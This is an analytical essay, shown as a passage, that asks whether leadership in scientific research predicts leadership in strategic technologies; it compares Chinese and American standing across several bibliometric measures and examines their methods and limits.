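# Does leadership in scientific research predict leadership in strategic technologies?

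## What is being claimed when research leadership is called a sign of future power?

A country has research leadership in a field when it publishes more influential science than any other country. Governments and think tanks often treat this as an early sign of economic and military power, especially in strategic technologies, which governments regard as decisive for that power. These include AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and energy. By this measure, China's future looks very strong. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and strategy think tank, counts highly cited papers in 74 technologies. Between 2021 and 2025, China published more of them than any other country in 69 of the 74, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, a March 2026 update in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site.

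Industrial capability does not always match research leadership. ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* put China's share of influential research on advanced aircraft engines at around 75 percent in 2025, up from almost nothing in 2005. But *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023), the report that launched the index, mentioned reports that Chinese-made jet engines were unreliable. It also said that China relied entirely on American and Swedish companies for the precision steel in the bearings of high-performance engines. In *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a *Nature* news article reposted on e-mc2.gr, one specialist uses the same example to argue that many influential papers need not bring engineering skill, manufacturing capacity or commercial success.

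### Two kinds of leadership

Research leadership is meaningful only if the measure is stated. The usual measure is the number of high-impact papers, those among the most cited in their field and year, in most counts the top 10 percent. ASPI totals these over five years. Other researchers count articles in leading journals. China also leads on this measure, with over 35 percent of the world total in 2022, according to *China's Rise in Global Research*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

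Technological leadership can mean having the best-performing products, producing the most, or controlling inputs that others cannot replace. A different country may lead in each. For jet engines, performance means thrust, fuel use and reliability, and production means the number of engines a country makes. The American and Swedish steel companies controlled inputs that Chinese engine-makers could not replace. Analysts use the term "chokepoint" for a product that others need and only one or a few suppliers can provide. A forecast that China will lead in jet engines could prove right on production and wrong on performance, so judging it requires knowing which kind of leadership the forecaster meant.

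The gap between papers and products is also most visible in performance. Gaida and colleagues concede that the skills behind leading engine research differ from those needed to make an engine extremely reliable. Reliability depends on a good deal of tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. One of their reviewers compared the situation to being good at origami without yet being able to make decent paper.

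### Proxy, leading indicator or cause

People who call research leadership a sign of power may mean that it is a proxy for strength a country already has. *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), comes close to this. Although its title refers to technologies, its figures for the areas in which the United States "retains a lead" are ASPI's shares of highly cited publications. Supporting the proxy reading requires comparing countries' rankings by papers with their rankings by products, output or inputs at the same date. Jet engines already count against this reading. Japan does too, from the opposite direction, because in 2018 it was far ahead of 30 other countries in patents per dollar of GDP, yet only a modest share of its papers were highly cited. Rodríguez-Navarro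 and Brito (2021), in *The link between countries' economic and scientific wealth has a complex dependence*, suspect that many Japanese papers report small improvements to products, which other scientists seldom cite. If they are right, citation counts understate the strength of countries whose researchers work closely with manufacturing.

Research leadership may instead be a leading indicator, a measure that tends to move before the thing it forecasts, whether or not it causes it. In August 2021, a Chinese test of a nuclear-capable hypersonic missile reportedly took American intelligence by surprise. China was producing 48 percent of the world's high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonics, and Gaida and colleagues argue that tracking such papers would have lessened the surprise. This could be true even if the papers did not lead to the missile,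 because a government that decides to pursue hypersonic flight will fund both, and the papers may become visible earlier.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks. The 48 percent covers papers from 2018 to 2022, so some came out after the test. It is also a single success, chosen after the result was known. The leading-indicator reading needs evidence from many technologies, including those in which a country led the research but did not go on to lead the technology.

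A research lead can reflect present weakness, which makes it a misleading proxy for current strength even if it is a leading indicator of later strength. Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* quotes ASPI analysts as saying that China is at times ahead in research because it is behind in development and commercialisation and is trying to catch up. Gaida and colleagues give a similar explanation for China's lead in engine research, saying that the Communist Party probably invested heavily in the field to overcome reliability problems and the steel chokepoint.

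The strongest reading is that research leadership causes technological strength, so that a country without the research would not have got the technology. Wartime radar is the classic illustration. Many of the people who led its development had spent the years before the war studying the atomic nucleus, with no weapon in view, and the armed forces turned out to need their training. Evidence for causation has to bear on what would have happened without the research. One could look for a sudden rise or cut in research that was unrelated to the state of industry, then compare the countries or fields it affected with the rest. Correlations between national spending and national output are not enough. *Publish or Patent* (2011), a study of such correlations, warns that regression cannot prove that an input causes an output.

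The causal reading matters most to governments, because it is the one that justifies paying for research in order to gain technology. If papers are only an indicator, a ministry that increases the number of highly cited papers will not make the country stronger by doing so.

Size and wealth make this harder to sort out because they increase both research output and technology production. If two countries had the same income per head and the same habits, but one had ten times the population, it would publish about ten times as many papers and make about ten times as many batteries, even if neither country's laboratories had any connection to its factories. A chart of the two countries would still show papers and batteries rising together.

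Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito compared universities' output of physical science and engineering papers in 69 countries with those countries' GDP. For 2006 to 2009, the correlation was 0.81 without the United States, an outlier, and 0.94 among the 22 countries that published most (1 would be a perfect straight line). Ranking the countries by papers in the top 10 percent by citations, the kind that ASPI counts, gave a similar result. Patents also rose with papers, though faster in some countries than in others. The link to GDP faded only for papers in the top 0.01 percent, where the correlation across the 16 leading countries was 0.38 and not statistically significant. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito take the correlation to mean that wealth pays for science, while someone using research to forecast power would want it to mean that science produces wealth.

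### Bush and the linear model

The causal reading owes much of its standing to *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report by Vannevar Bush, the director of America's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. Bush called basic research, which is done without practical ends in view, "the pacemaker of technological progress". He argued that it builds up scientific capital, which the makers of new products draw on. He pointed to penicillin and radar, and to the millions of people who in 1939 worked in industries that had not existed at the end of the First World War, such as radio, plastics and synthetic fibres.

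Bush also applied the argument to nations, warning that a country that depends on others for its new basic knowledge will see its industry advance slowly and will compete poorly in world trade, whatever its mechanical skill. Yet just before this warning, he admitted that nineteenth-century Americans had greatly advanced the practical arts while building largely on the discoveries of European scientists. He thought the country could no longer do this because Europe lay in ruins and new applications would depend on basic knowledge more than ever. That may have been a reasonable guess in 1945, but the passage compares no countries to support it.

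Bush claimed less than later users of his argument sometimes suppose. He said science could serve the nation only as a member of a team, so he considered it necessary but not sufficient. He also wanted the United States to have a strong basic science of its own, which a country can have without leading the world in it.

The tidier version of the idea is the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and then to production and diffusion. Many writers trace it to Bush, but Godin (2009), in *The Making of Science, Technology…*, argues that Bush asserted a causal link between basic research and its uses without setting out a sequence of steps. Godin credits the model to industrialists, consultants and business schools, with help from economists. By the early 1950s it was official doctrine at the National Science Foundation, the agency that grew out of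 Bush's proposal. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* quotes the foundation's second annual report, which listed basic research, applied research and development and said that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding".

Few scholars defend the model now. Godin cites the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who says everyone knows it is dead, and the historian David Edgerton, who doubts that anyone ever really held it. Godin thinks the model lasted because the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, standardised the collection of research figures under these same headings, while rival models had no statistics of their own.

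If the model were true, papers would come first, and a country that led in them would have a head start at every later stage. This can fail to happen because knowledge also moves from workshops back to laboratories, and because it crosses borders, as Americans found in the nineteenth century.

### What ASPI claims

The plainest modern statement of the claim is in an August 2024 summary on the website of ASPI's *Critical Technology Tracker* (2023). In it, ASPI calls highly cited papers a "leading indicator" of how well a country's research is doing, what the country is aiming for strategically, and what it may later be able to do in science and technology. ASPI adds that the purpose is not to judge where countries stand now. ASPI repeated the point in December 2025, when The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) said that the index measures research performance in critical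 technologies, not a country's overall strength in them.

Its case for the other two rests on patents. Gaida and colleagues report that patents cite 80 percent of the papers in the top 0.01 percent by citations, 60 percent of those in the top 0.1 percent and 40 percent of those in the top 1 percent, but almost none of the bottom half. Patents that cite papers directly are also worth 26 percent more than comparable patents that do not. This is good evidence that influential science contributes to invention, but it does not show that the invention happens in the country that published the science, as a forecast about nations requires.

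ASPI acknowledges much of this. Gaida and colleagues say that their snapshot cannot capture every commercial use, how quickly populations adopt new technologies, or the amount and quality of secret research. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023), a short companion paper, lists investment, manufacturing and the right policies as other factors in turning research into technology.

The headline claims are not always as cautious. Gaida and colleagues open by declaring that Western democracies are losing the global technological competition. The index also includes a "technology monopoly risk" rating, and the March 2026 update rated 41 of the 74 technologies high, with China in the lead. A high rating requires the leading country to publish more than three times as much high-impact research as its nearest rival and to host at least eight of the ten top institutions. Both criteria are based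 on counts of papers. The Strategist concludes from the rating that in many critical fields the question is now how to avoid depending on China for technology, which is a conclusion about supply. ASPI's plans to add patents to the index also reflect the old sequence, since its website describes patents as the next stage of the technology lifecycle.

### What a fair test looks like

A fair test of the forecast needs a research lead at one date, a technology outcome at a later date, and an estimate of what size and wealth alone would have predicted. Suppose R is a country's share of high-impact papers in a field in the starting year, G its GDP and W its income per head in the same year, and T its share of some technology outcome a set number of years later. One can then fit

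T = a + bR + cG + dW + error

across many countries and fields. If b is clearly above zero, research shares carry information about the future that size and wealth do not. If b shrinks to nothing once G and W are in the equation, the papers were only telling us which countries are big and rich.

Anyone testing the claim has to choose the outcome (performance, production or control of inputs) and the time lag before looking at the results, because some combination will nearly always fit. It also helps to control for the country's technological position in the starting year, since influence may run from industry to science. *Unfolding the innovation system for the development of countries* (2017), which tracked science, patents and exports together, found that a country's present technologies reveal more about its future science than its present science reveals about its future technologies.

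Even if research leadership clearly predicted later leadership in strategic technologies, that would show only that it is a leading indicator, not a cause. A third factor, such as a government's determination to lead a particular field, could produce both the papers and the products.

The date requirement also limits which record can serve as evidence. In ASPI's figures, the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007, and China led in 57 of the same 64 in 2019–2023. Most of China's lead is too recent to have had its consequences, so for now the forecast has to be tested mainly against the older American lead. Someone who used the 2003–2007 figures as a forecast in 2007 would have named the United States as the coming technological leader in almost every field on the list.

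## Who leads in research today, and how far does the answer depend on the measure?

China leads on most counts of published research, and by a wide margin in chemistry, engineering and materials science. The United States leads in the health sciences, and a larger fraction of its papers become highly cited. China's lead is widest in ASPI's tracker, but that result depends on choices ASPI's analysts make at each stage of the count.

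### How ASPI counts papers

ASPI writes search terms for each technology and uses them to find papers in the Web of Science Core Collection, a database of journal articles and conference papers. ASPI leaves out book reviews, letters and retracted papers. The August 2024 edition covered 6.8 million papers from 2003 to 2023, according to ASPI's *Methodology*.

The analysts then keep the most cited 10 percent of papers from each year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. They divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors so that a paper by dozens of people doesn't count dozens of times. Each author of a five-author paper gets 20 percent, and if one of them lists two institutions, each institution gets 10 percent. Suppose three of the authors work in China, one works in the United States and the fifth lists an institution in each country. China then gets 70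 percent of the paper and the United States 30 percent. A country's score in a technology is the sum of these fractions over five years.

As a check, ASPI also ranks countries by H-index, the largest number h for which a country has h papers with at least h citations each. When different countries rank first on the two measures, ASPI treats the lead as too close to call.

ASPI uses search terms to decide which papers belong to a technology and revises them from time to time, so some of the change between editions can come from those revisions. The March 2026 update covers 2021 to 2025, so its newest papers had only a few months to collect citations. At that age, one or two citations can decide whether a paper makes the top 10 percent. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) allows at least two years before it judges a paper's influence, so its latest figures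 on highly cited papers stop at 2022, according to its *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*.

ASPI works out its "technology monopoly risk" rating from the same scores. A technology rates medium if the leading country has at least twice the high-impact output of its nearest rival and at least five of the world's top ten institutions. It rates high if the country has at least three times the output and at least eight of the institutions. All other technologies rate low. Because the leader must meet both thresholds, a technology would still rate low if the leading country had 3.5 times its rival's output but only four of the top institutions.

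### The shift from the United States to China

The United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007, but its lead eroded gradually. By 2013–2017 China was ahead of the United States in 28 of them, according to *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024). China built its lead in advanced materials on large gains from the late 2000s onwards, but it edged ahead in chip design and fabrication only in the 2020s.

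In the March 2026 update, China ranked first in 69 technologies, three more than in December 2025. According to The Strategist, the three new ones were natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy, all of which the United States had narrowly led. The number of technologies at high monopoly risk rose from 33 to 41. India now ranks second, ahead of the United States, in 16 of the technologies that China leads. The European Union leads in three if it is counted as a single country.

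These totals are not quite comparable with those for 2003–2007, because ASPI added ten technologies in December 2025, and China led in eight of them. ASPI chose the technologies after consulting widely and reviewing the technology strategies of Australia and its allies, so the list reflects those governments' concerns. It includes little medicine, the field where American research is strongest. Only seven of the 64 technologies on the 2024 list were biotechnologies. Counting the technologies each country leads also ignores the size of the lead and the size of the field.

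ASPI's figures on researchers give a different leader, the United States. ASPI traces the careers of highly cited authors through ORCID, a registry in which researchers list their posts and degrees. The Strategist reported in December 2025 that the United States employs the largest share of the researchers who wrote the top 1 percent of papers, and also of those who wrote the top 10 percent. Registration is voluntary, so the figures miss some researchers and may miss more in some countries than in others. But the analytics company Clarivate, which publishes an annual list of the world's most cited researchers, also finds more of them in the United States than anywhere else. Andrews and Shaffer's *American Research Influence Slips as China's Rises* adds that China is gaining rapidly. A country can lead in highly cited papers without leading in highly cited researchers if those papers are spread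 across many teams that each have only a few.

Most of the tracker's funding came from one side of the rivalry it describes. The US State Department and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, supported the work that built it in 2022 and 2023, and the Australian government paid for part of the 2024 update. ASPI now sells licences to the tracker, with three technologies free to view, and the revenue funds the research, according to ASPI's *Research*. The funding is a reason to be careful with the choice of technologies and the word "monopoly", but less of a reason to doubt the counts, because researchers who use other databases and methods also find China ahead on output.

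### All papers, and the best ones

China produced 31 percent of the 3.5 million science and engineering papers published worldwide in 2024, the United States 12 percent and India 7 percent, according to *Discovery* (2026), a report by the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. In 2014 the United States led, with about 428,000 papers to China's 379,000.

Raw counts include a good deal of bad work. NCSES warns about paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers and sell places on the list of authors, and whose output reportedly doubles every 18 months. It therefore also publishes a measure of influence. If a country published A papers in a year, and H of them are among the world's top 1 percent by citations for their field and year, its score is

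S = H / A

The world average is 1 percent. Between 2006 and 2022, the United States fell from 1.87 percent to 1.68 and China rose from 0.42 to 1.30, so most of the convergence came from China's rise.

The American advantage varies by field. In the health sciences, 1.86 percent of American papers reached the top 1 percent, against 1.06 percent of Chinese papers. In computer science the figures were 2.01 and 1.33 percent, and in materials science 2.09 and 1.55 percent. In chemistry the two countries were almost level. China's best score by far, 3.32 percent, was in the social sciences, which make up less than 2 percent of its papers. A high score can simply mean that a country publishes only a few, carefully selected papers in a field.

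S is a rate, so it does not show which country produces more top papers. Multiplying each country's rate by its number of papers in 2022 gives roughly 11,600 top papers for China and 7,500 for the United States. The true gap is smaller because the rates credit a joint paper in full to every country involved, while the paper counts divide it among them, and the United States has far more joint papers. Over ten years, China Daily reported 76,271 top papers for China, 11 fewer than for the United States. *China's rise as global scientific powerhouse* (2025) also finds that China has closed the gap in the top 1 percent, and that it specialises in electrical and electronic engineering, materials science, physics and chemistry.

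A country's total number of good papers is probably a better predictor of its technological strength than the share of its papers that are good. A good paper is no less useful to a company because the same country also published ten poor ones. The share is more useful for judging how well a research system spends its money, or how good its typical scientist is.

The answer also depends on which publications are counted. NCSES uses Scopus, while ASPI uses the Web of Science. NCSES's *Technical Appendix* (2026) cites a comparison that found 27 million documents in Scopus and 23 million in the Web of Science, but only 18 million in both. NCSES also leaves conference papers out of its measure of highly cited work, while ASPI includes them. This difference matters most in computer science, where researchers present much of their best work at conferences.

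### Counting papers in chosen journals

The Nature Index doesn't use citations, which take years to build up. It counts articles in 178 publications that researchers have picked as the best, about 125,000 in 2025. Its main measure, Share, divides each article among countries according to where its authors work, much as ASPI does.

According to *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026), a press release from the index's publisher, Springer Nature, China's Share in the index grew by 22.4 percent between 2024 and 2025 and the American Share by 4.2 percent, adjusted for changes in the total number of articles. The 2026 edition added 17 applied-science journals, a conference and 15 social-science journals. These additions do not explain China's growth, because Springer Nature also added their articles to the 2024 figures.

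The United States still leads in the health and social sciences, but China leads in the other five subjects, according to Yue and Guo (2026) in *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength*, a report for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In chemistry, China has 53 percent of the world's Nature Index Share and the United States has 15 percent. Nine of the ten highest-ranked institutions are Chinese, and the other is Harvard, in third place.

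An uncited article adds as much to a country's Share in the Nature Index as a landmark discovery, provided both appear in listed journals. Springer Nature, which publishes the index, advises against using it alone to judge institutions and recommends also looking at other outputs such as data, software and patents. The index covers only about one in thirty of the world's papers, so the choice of journals matters a great deal. However, a broader count of leading journals gives the same order. According to ITIF (2026), the United States produced 60 percent of the papers in top journals in 1980 but about 25 percent in 2022, roughly level with the European Union and well behind China.

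### Do Chinese scientists mostly cite each other?

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country more than its size would explain. This home bias could inflate a country's position in any ranking that relies on citations. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured the bias using 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals.

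Chinese papers supplied 57.2 percent of the citations to Chinese articles. American papers supplied 37.1 percent of the citations to American articles. Some of this is only size. If scientists took no notice of nationality, a country that wrote 15 percent of the world's papers would supply about 15 percent of the citations to every country's work, including its own. Qiu and colleagues therefore define

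home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

China's home bias is 42.3 percentage points, which implies that it wrote about 15 percent of the world's papers over the period. Iran and India have the next largest home bias, at 23.2 points each, and the United States has 15.9. China had the largest home bias in 18 of 20 fields, and its overall figure was already 28.5 points in 2000.

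To correct the rankings, Qiu and colleagues reduce each country's home citations to the number its size predicts and leave its foreign citations unchanged. This is equivalent to multiplying the country's total by one minus its home bias. The correction reduces China's citations from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million and those of the United States from 81 million to about 68 million. China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany.

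China's fourth place is based on the whole period from 2000 to 2021, so it is a poor guide to the country's position today. China's share of articles in these journals rose from 1.1 percent to 25.8 percent over that period, and papers from the early 2000s have had two decades to collect citations. By 2021 China was the largest publisher in 7 of the 20 fields, and the United States in the other 13.

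The long period also affects the benchmark. China's share of world papers averaged about 15 percent over the two decades but was above 27 percent by 2022 in NCSES's figures, so a recent Chinese paper has many more potential Chinese readers than the average suggests. This cannot be the main explanation for China's home bias, which was still about 30 points larger than the average country's when Qiu and colleagues ran regressions on four shorter periods, field by field.

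Foreign neglect is a harder problem for the method. If foreign scientists overlook Chinese papers, the home share of citations rises even if Chinese scientists cite one another no more than they should. For example, a country that writes 15 percent of the world's papers might deserve 100 citations, 15 from home and 85 from abroad. If foreigners overlook half of what they ought to cite, the country receives 57.5 citations. About 26 percent of these come from home, so its measured home bias is 11 points. The correction then lowers its total to about 51, so the country loses citations first to neglect and again to the correction.

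Foreign neglect of Chinese work cannot plausibly explain China's high home share on its own. If Chinese scientists cited one another as often as the benchmark predicts, foreigners would have to cite Chinese work at about an eighth of the expected rate. There is also evidence of excessive citing at home. Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a large home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. They also point to earlier work on nanotechnology that found more citing within institutions and national networks in China than elsewhere. They suggest that scientists may cite colleagues who influence grants and promotions.

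Scientists abroad probably still neglect some Chinese work. Qiu and colleagues accept that scientific knowledge meets friction as it spreads, and cite their own earlier study of chemistry. *‘All things are in flux’*, a review of Chinese science, reports that joint papers led from outside China, often from the United States, tend to gain more citations worldwide than joint papers led from China. Foreign neglect of Chinese-led work could explain this gap, but so could weaker Chinese-led papers. Controlling for distance and language made little difference to China's home bias, though these controls would not detect prejudice or unfamiliarity. Qiu and colleagues do not try to separate the possible causes. Foreign neglect and Chinese scientists' preference for citing work from home probably both play a part, with the preference having the larger effect, which would put China somewhere between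 second and fourth for the period as a whole.

ASPI counts citations from every country, so home bias will lift some Chinese papers into its top 10 percent and push other papers out. Correcting for this would be most likely to erase narrow leads, perhaps including those China has only just taken, and much less likely to erase a lead of three to one. Home bias cannot explain China's position in the Nature Index, which does not use citations.

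### Who leads the teams

A country's scientists can appear on many influential papers without having directed the work. Wu, Esposito and Evans (2024), in *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science*, tried to identify who led the research in nearly 6 million papers whose authors came from two different parts of the world. Their machine-learning model draws on authors' statements of who did what to estimate the probability that each author led the team. They counted anyone with a probability above 0.65 as a leader.

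*Shifting power asymmetries in scientific teams reveal China's rising leadership* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that the share of leaders in collaborations between the United States and China who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 30 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2023. If the trend continues in a straight line, the two countries will have equal numbers of leaders in 2027 or 2028. China drew level with the United Kingdom in 2019.

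The forecasts for strategic technologies are similar. Wu and colleagues expect equal numbers before 2030 in 8 of 11 areas that the US National Science Foundation considers critical, including AI, semiconductors and energy. In biotechnology, they expect equal numbers between 2030 and 2035.

These figures partly reflect how many Chinese scientists take part. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a "lead premium", a country's share of the leaders minus its share of the other team members. If China supplied 45 percent of the leaders in joint projects and 60 percent of the other members, its lead premium would be minus 15 points and that of the United States plus 15. On the current trend, the two countries' premiums would not be equal until after 2087, and in high-impact journals they never would be.

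The 2087 date deserves little weight, since it comes from extending a trend of about fourteen years for another six decades. The premium is also an odd measure of national strength, because China could raise it by keeping its junior scientists out of joint projects, without improving its science. The premium does suggest that American scientists still hold a disproportionate number of the senior roles when the two countries work together.

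The analysis leaves out research that a country does alone. Only 16 percent of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2024, down from 22 percent in 2018, compared with 41 percent of American papers, according to NCSES. The study therefore doesn't measure who leads the teams behind most Chinese research, or how good that research is.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Leader | What the measure misses |
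|---|---|---|
| High-impact papers in 74 technologies, 2021–2025 (The Strategist) | China, in 69 | The size of each lead; the effect of home bias; the eventual influence of very recent papers |
| Workplaces of the authors of top-1-percent papers, 2020–2024 (The Strategist) | United States | Researchers without an ORCID record |
| All science and engineering papers, 2024 (NCSES) | China, 31 percent to 12 | Quality, including the output of paper mills |
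| Share of a country's own papers in the top 1 percent, 2022 (NCSES) | United States, 1.68 percent to 1.30 | The total number of top papers; conference papers |
| Number of top-1-percent papers over ten years (China Daily) | United States, by 11 papers | Home bias; how fast the balance has shifted within the ten years |
| Share of articles in 178 chosen publications, 2025 (*Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences*) | China overall; United States in health and social sciences | Influence after publication; work published elsewhere |
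| Citations to articles in leading journals, 2000–2021, adjusted for home bias (Qiu and colleagues) | United States; China fourth | Recent change; foreign neglect of Chinese work |
| Leaders of joint US–Chinese teams, 2023 (Wu and colleagues) | United States, 55 percent to 45 | All research without a foreign partner |

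## Can any measure show where science is heading?

The measures above all count research that has already been published, and most also depend on later citations. Lockhart, Sourati, Shi and Evans (2026), in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, tried to measure where research is going by separating two kinds of leadership. A country shows emergence when its scientists publish close to research areas that are already converging and growing fast. It shows prescience when its scientists combine ideas in ways that look surprising at first but much less so two years later. Using tens of millions of papers published since 1990, Lockhart and colleagues find that China took the lead in emergence about a decade ago, while the United States and Europe still lead in prescient work that joins distant disciplines.

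### Why counts look backward

Unusual work is the slowest to gather citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed articles published in 2001 and called a paper novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1 percent by citations in the first few years, but more likely to reach it in the long run. One example they give is a 2004 paper on a microscope that images a block of tissue, shaves off a thin slice and images the next layer. Neuroscientists now use the method to trace connections in the brain, but the paper did not enter the top 1 percent in biology until 2012. ASPI's five-year ranking will tend to undercount work like this.

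Lockhart and colleagues also object that paper counts cannot show which countries start trends and which join them. A hundred papers on a crowded topic add as much to a country's total as a hundred papers that each open a new topic.

### Emergence

To measure emergence, Lockhart and colleagues first build a map of concepts. For each year, they record the authors and keywords of each paper from the past five years. These form a hypergraph, a network in which each paper links all its authors and keywords at once. By 2020, a five-year window held more than 1.5 million different keywords.

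A program then takes random walks of about 20 steps through the network. It starts at a keyword, picks a paper that uses it, picks an author or another keyword from that paper, and moves to a different paper with that author or keyword. The program removes the authors from the resulting chain and treats the remaining keywords as a sentence. A language model then places keywords that often share a chain close together on the map. Because the walks pass through people, two concepts can be neighbours even if no paper mentions both, provided the same researchers or their co-authors work on them.

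Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tested this kind of map on past discoveries. Using only papers published before 2001, they picked the 50 materials most likely to have each of three electrical properties, from about 100,000 candidates. By 2018 their picks had proved right about twice as often as those of a model that used only the text of abstracts. In a test on COVID-19, 38 percent of the drugs they picked from pre-2020 papers entered a clinical trial within a year, compared with 10 percent for the text-only model. These tests show that the map is good at anticipating what scientists will study next. They are weaker evidence that it can predict what will work, since a drug counted as a success once it entered a trial, whether or not it helped patients.

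The map also depends on how many walks the program takes. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Barron and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reran the thermoelectric and COVID-19 tests with different numbers of walks. More walks sometimes improved the forecasts and sometimes made them worse, and the best number was often clear only in hindsight. Lockhart and colleagues take as many walks as there are keywords in the window, and their robustness checks do not vary the number. A poor choice would probably do more to blur the results for every country than to favour one.

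Next, they look for areas. An area is a keyword and its 24 nearest neighbours on the map, 25 keywords in all. Each area gets four scores:

- Growth: how fast authors' use of the central keyword rose over five years. Lockhart and colleagues fit the curve a·e^(bt) + c to the yearly mentions and take b.
- Fit: how closely the mentions follow that curve, which screens out keywords whose growth is not exponential.
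- Prevalence: the keyword's share of all keyword mentions in the field that year.
- Convergence: how quickly the 25 keywords have moved closer together over three years.

For example, if the average distance between an area's keywords fell from 0.60 to 0.45 over the three years, its convergence score would be −0.05 a year. More negative scores rank higher. Lockhart and colleagues rank the areas on each score, average the four ranks and call the top 1 percent emerging. They do this separately for 19 disciplines so that large fields don't crowd out small ones.

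Finally, they place each paper on the map at the average position of its keywords and measure its distance to the nearest emerging area in its disciplines. They classify the closest 5 percent as emerging papers.

A research area counts as emerging only if it is already growing and fairly common, so emergence measures trends that have begun. It works as a forecast only if those trends continue.

### Prescience

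For prescience, Lockhart and colleagues use a model that estimates how naturally a set of keywords goes together. The model gives each keyword a probability of belonging to each of many hidden dimensions, which roughly match scientific fields. The probability of a combination is

p = Σ (θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θₙ)

where θ₁ is the first keyword's probability of belonging to a given dimension, θ₂ the second's, and so on, and the sum runs over all the dimensions. Suppose there are only two dimensions, biology and computing. One keyword is 0.9 biology and 0.1 computing, and another is 0.1 biology and 0.9 computing. Then p = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If biologists take up the second keyword until it is half biology and half computing, p rises to 0.50.

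The other two steps are

surprise = −ln p

prescience = surprise at publication − surprise two years later

Real papers have more keywords and the model has many more dimensions, so p can be tiny. If a combination has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ when the paper appears, its surprise is about 46. If the probability has risen to 0.6 two years later, the surprise has fallen to about 0.5, and the paper's prescience is the difference, 45.5. The top 5 percent of papers in each field count as prescient.

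Lockhart and colleagues describe high-prescience combinations as ones that became routine, but a combination can score high without becoming routine. Prescience is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a combination's later probability to its earlier one. A combination that went from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ would score 23, though it would still be extremely unlikely.

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023), Shi and Evans trained a model on papers from earlier years, then gave it pairs of keyword combinations, one from a real paper and one random. In biomedicine, the model rated the real one as more likely 98 percent of the time. This is easier than predicting which new combination will catch on, because most random combinations make little sense.

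Lockhart and colleagues run the model twice, once on a paper's keywords, which they call its content, and once on the journals and conferences it cites, which they call its context. A paper can be surprising in one way and ordinary in the other. Shi and Evans give the example of a paper that introduced a program for searching protein and DNA databases. It was in the 15th percentile for surprising content, because searching such databases was a familiar idea, but in the 97th for surprising context, because it drew on both computing and biology. Across biomedicine, they found no correlation between the two kinds of surprise.

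### Who leads on the new measures

China leads in emergence and in its share of content-prescient papers. The United States and Europe lead in context prescience, though China's share has risen on every measure.

China took the lead in emergence while the United States still published more papers, so size alone cannot explain that lead. For example, a country with 20 percent of the world's papers and 26 percent of the emerging ones would have 6.5 percent of its papers in the emerging group, against 5 percent for the world. It is less clear how long the lead in emergence preceded the lead in volume. China's share of fundamental research articles passed that of the United States in 2019, about three years after China took the lead in emergence, according to a Chinese report that Pielke (2026) discusses in *China and the Endless Frontier*. But *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive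 Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) cites American figures that put the change in 2016, at almost the same time as the lead in emergence. The gap may be longer in the count that Lockhart and colleagues use, which credits a joint paper in full to every country involved and so favours the United States.

There are also results for six areas of interest to the US government: biomedical technology, AI, advanced communications, disaster prevention, data management and security, and energy. China leads on emergence in most of them. The United States leads on prescience, most clearly in AI and biomedicine. The estimates are less certain for the smaller fields.

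Lockhart and colleagues say in their abstract that the patterns also hold in semiconductors, but the area-by-area results in their supplement have no panel for them.

### How well the results hold up

Lockhart and colleagues repeated the analysis in OpenAlex, a larger and less selective database than the Web of Science, and found similar patterns. They also tested crediting each paper only to the country of its first, last or corresponding author, and counting only papers whose authors all worked in one country. China's rise in emergence appeared in all of these analyses.

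The most useful check tests the effect of a country's size, since a country that publishes a quarter of the world's papers could set a trend just because its own scientists follow one another. Lockhart and colleagues retrained their models without the papers of the United States, China or the European Union in turn, then scored the excluded papers. Emergence and context prescience barely changed. Content prescience fell for all three, so some of it comes from scientists picking up their compatriots' vocabulary. China's lead in content prescience is therefore weaker evidence of world leadership than its lead in emergence.

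How countries compare on context prescience depends on the threshold used. Chinese papers cluster between the 90th and 95th percentiles, while American and European papers are over-represented in the top 1 percent, where the Western lead is largest. Chinese scientists are also over-represented among papers whose combinations became less likely after publication. Lockhart and colleagues conclude that Chinese research has higher variance, with more failures as well as more successes.

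The analysis leaves out papers in languages other than English, and China has a large scientific literature in Chinese. The researchers reply that 80 to 95 percent of academic publishing is in English, depending on the field. The omission hides some Chinese research, but it could also make an idea already familiar in Chinese journals look surprising when it first appears in English.

### Other evidence on novelty

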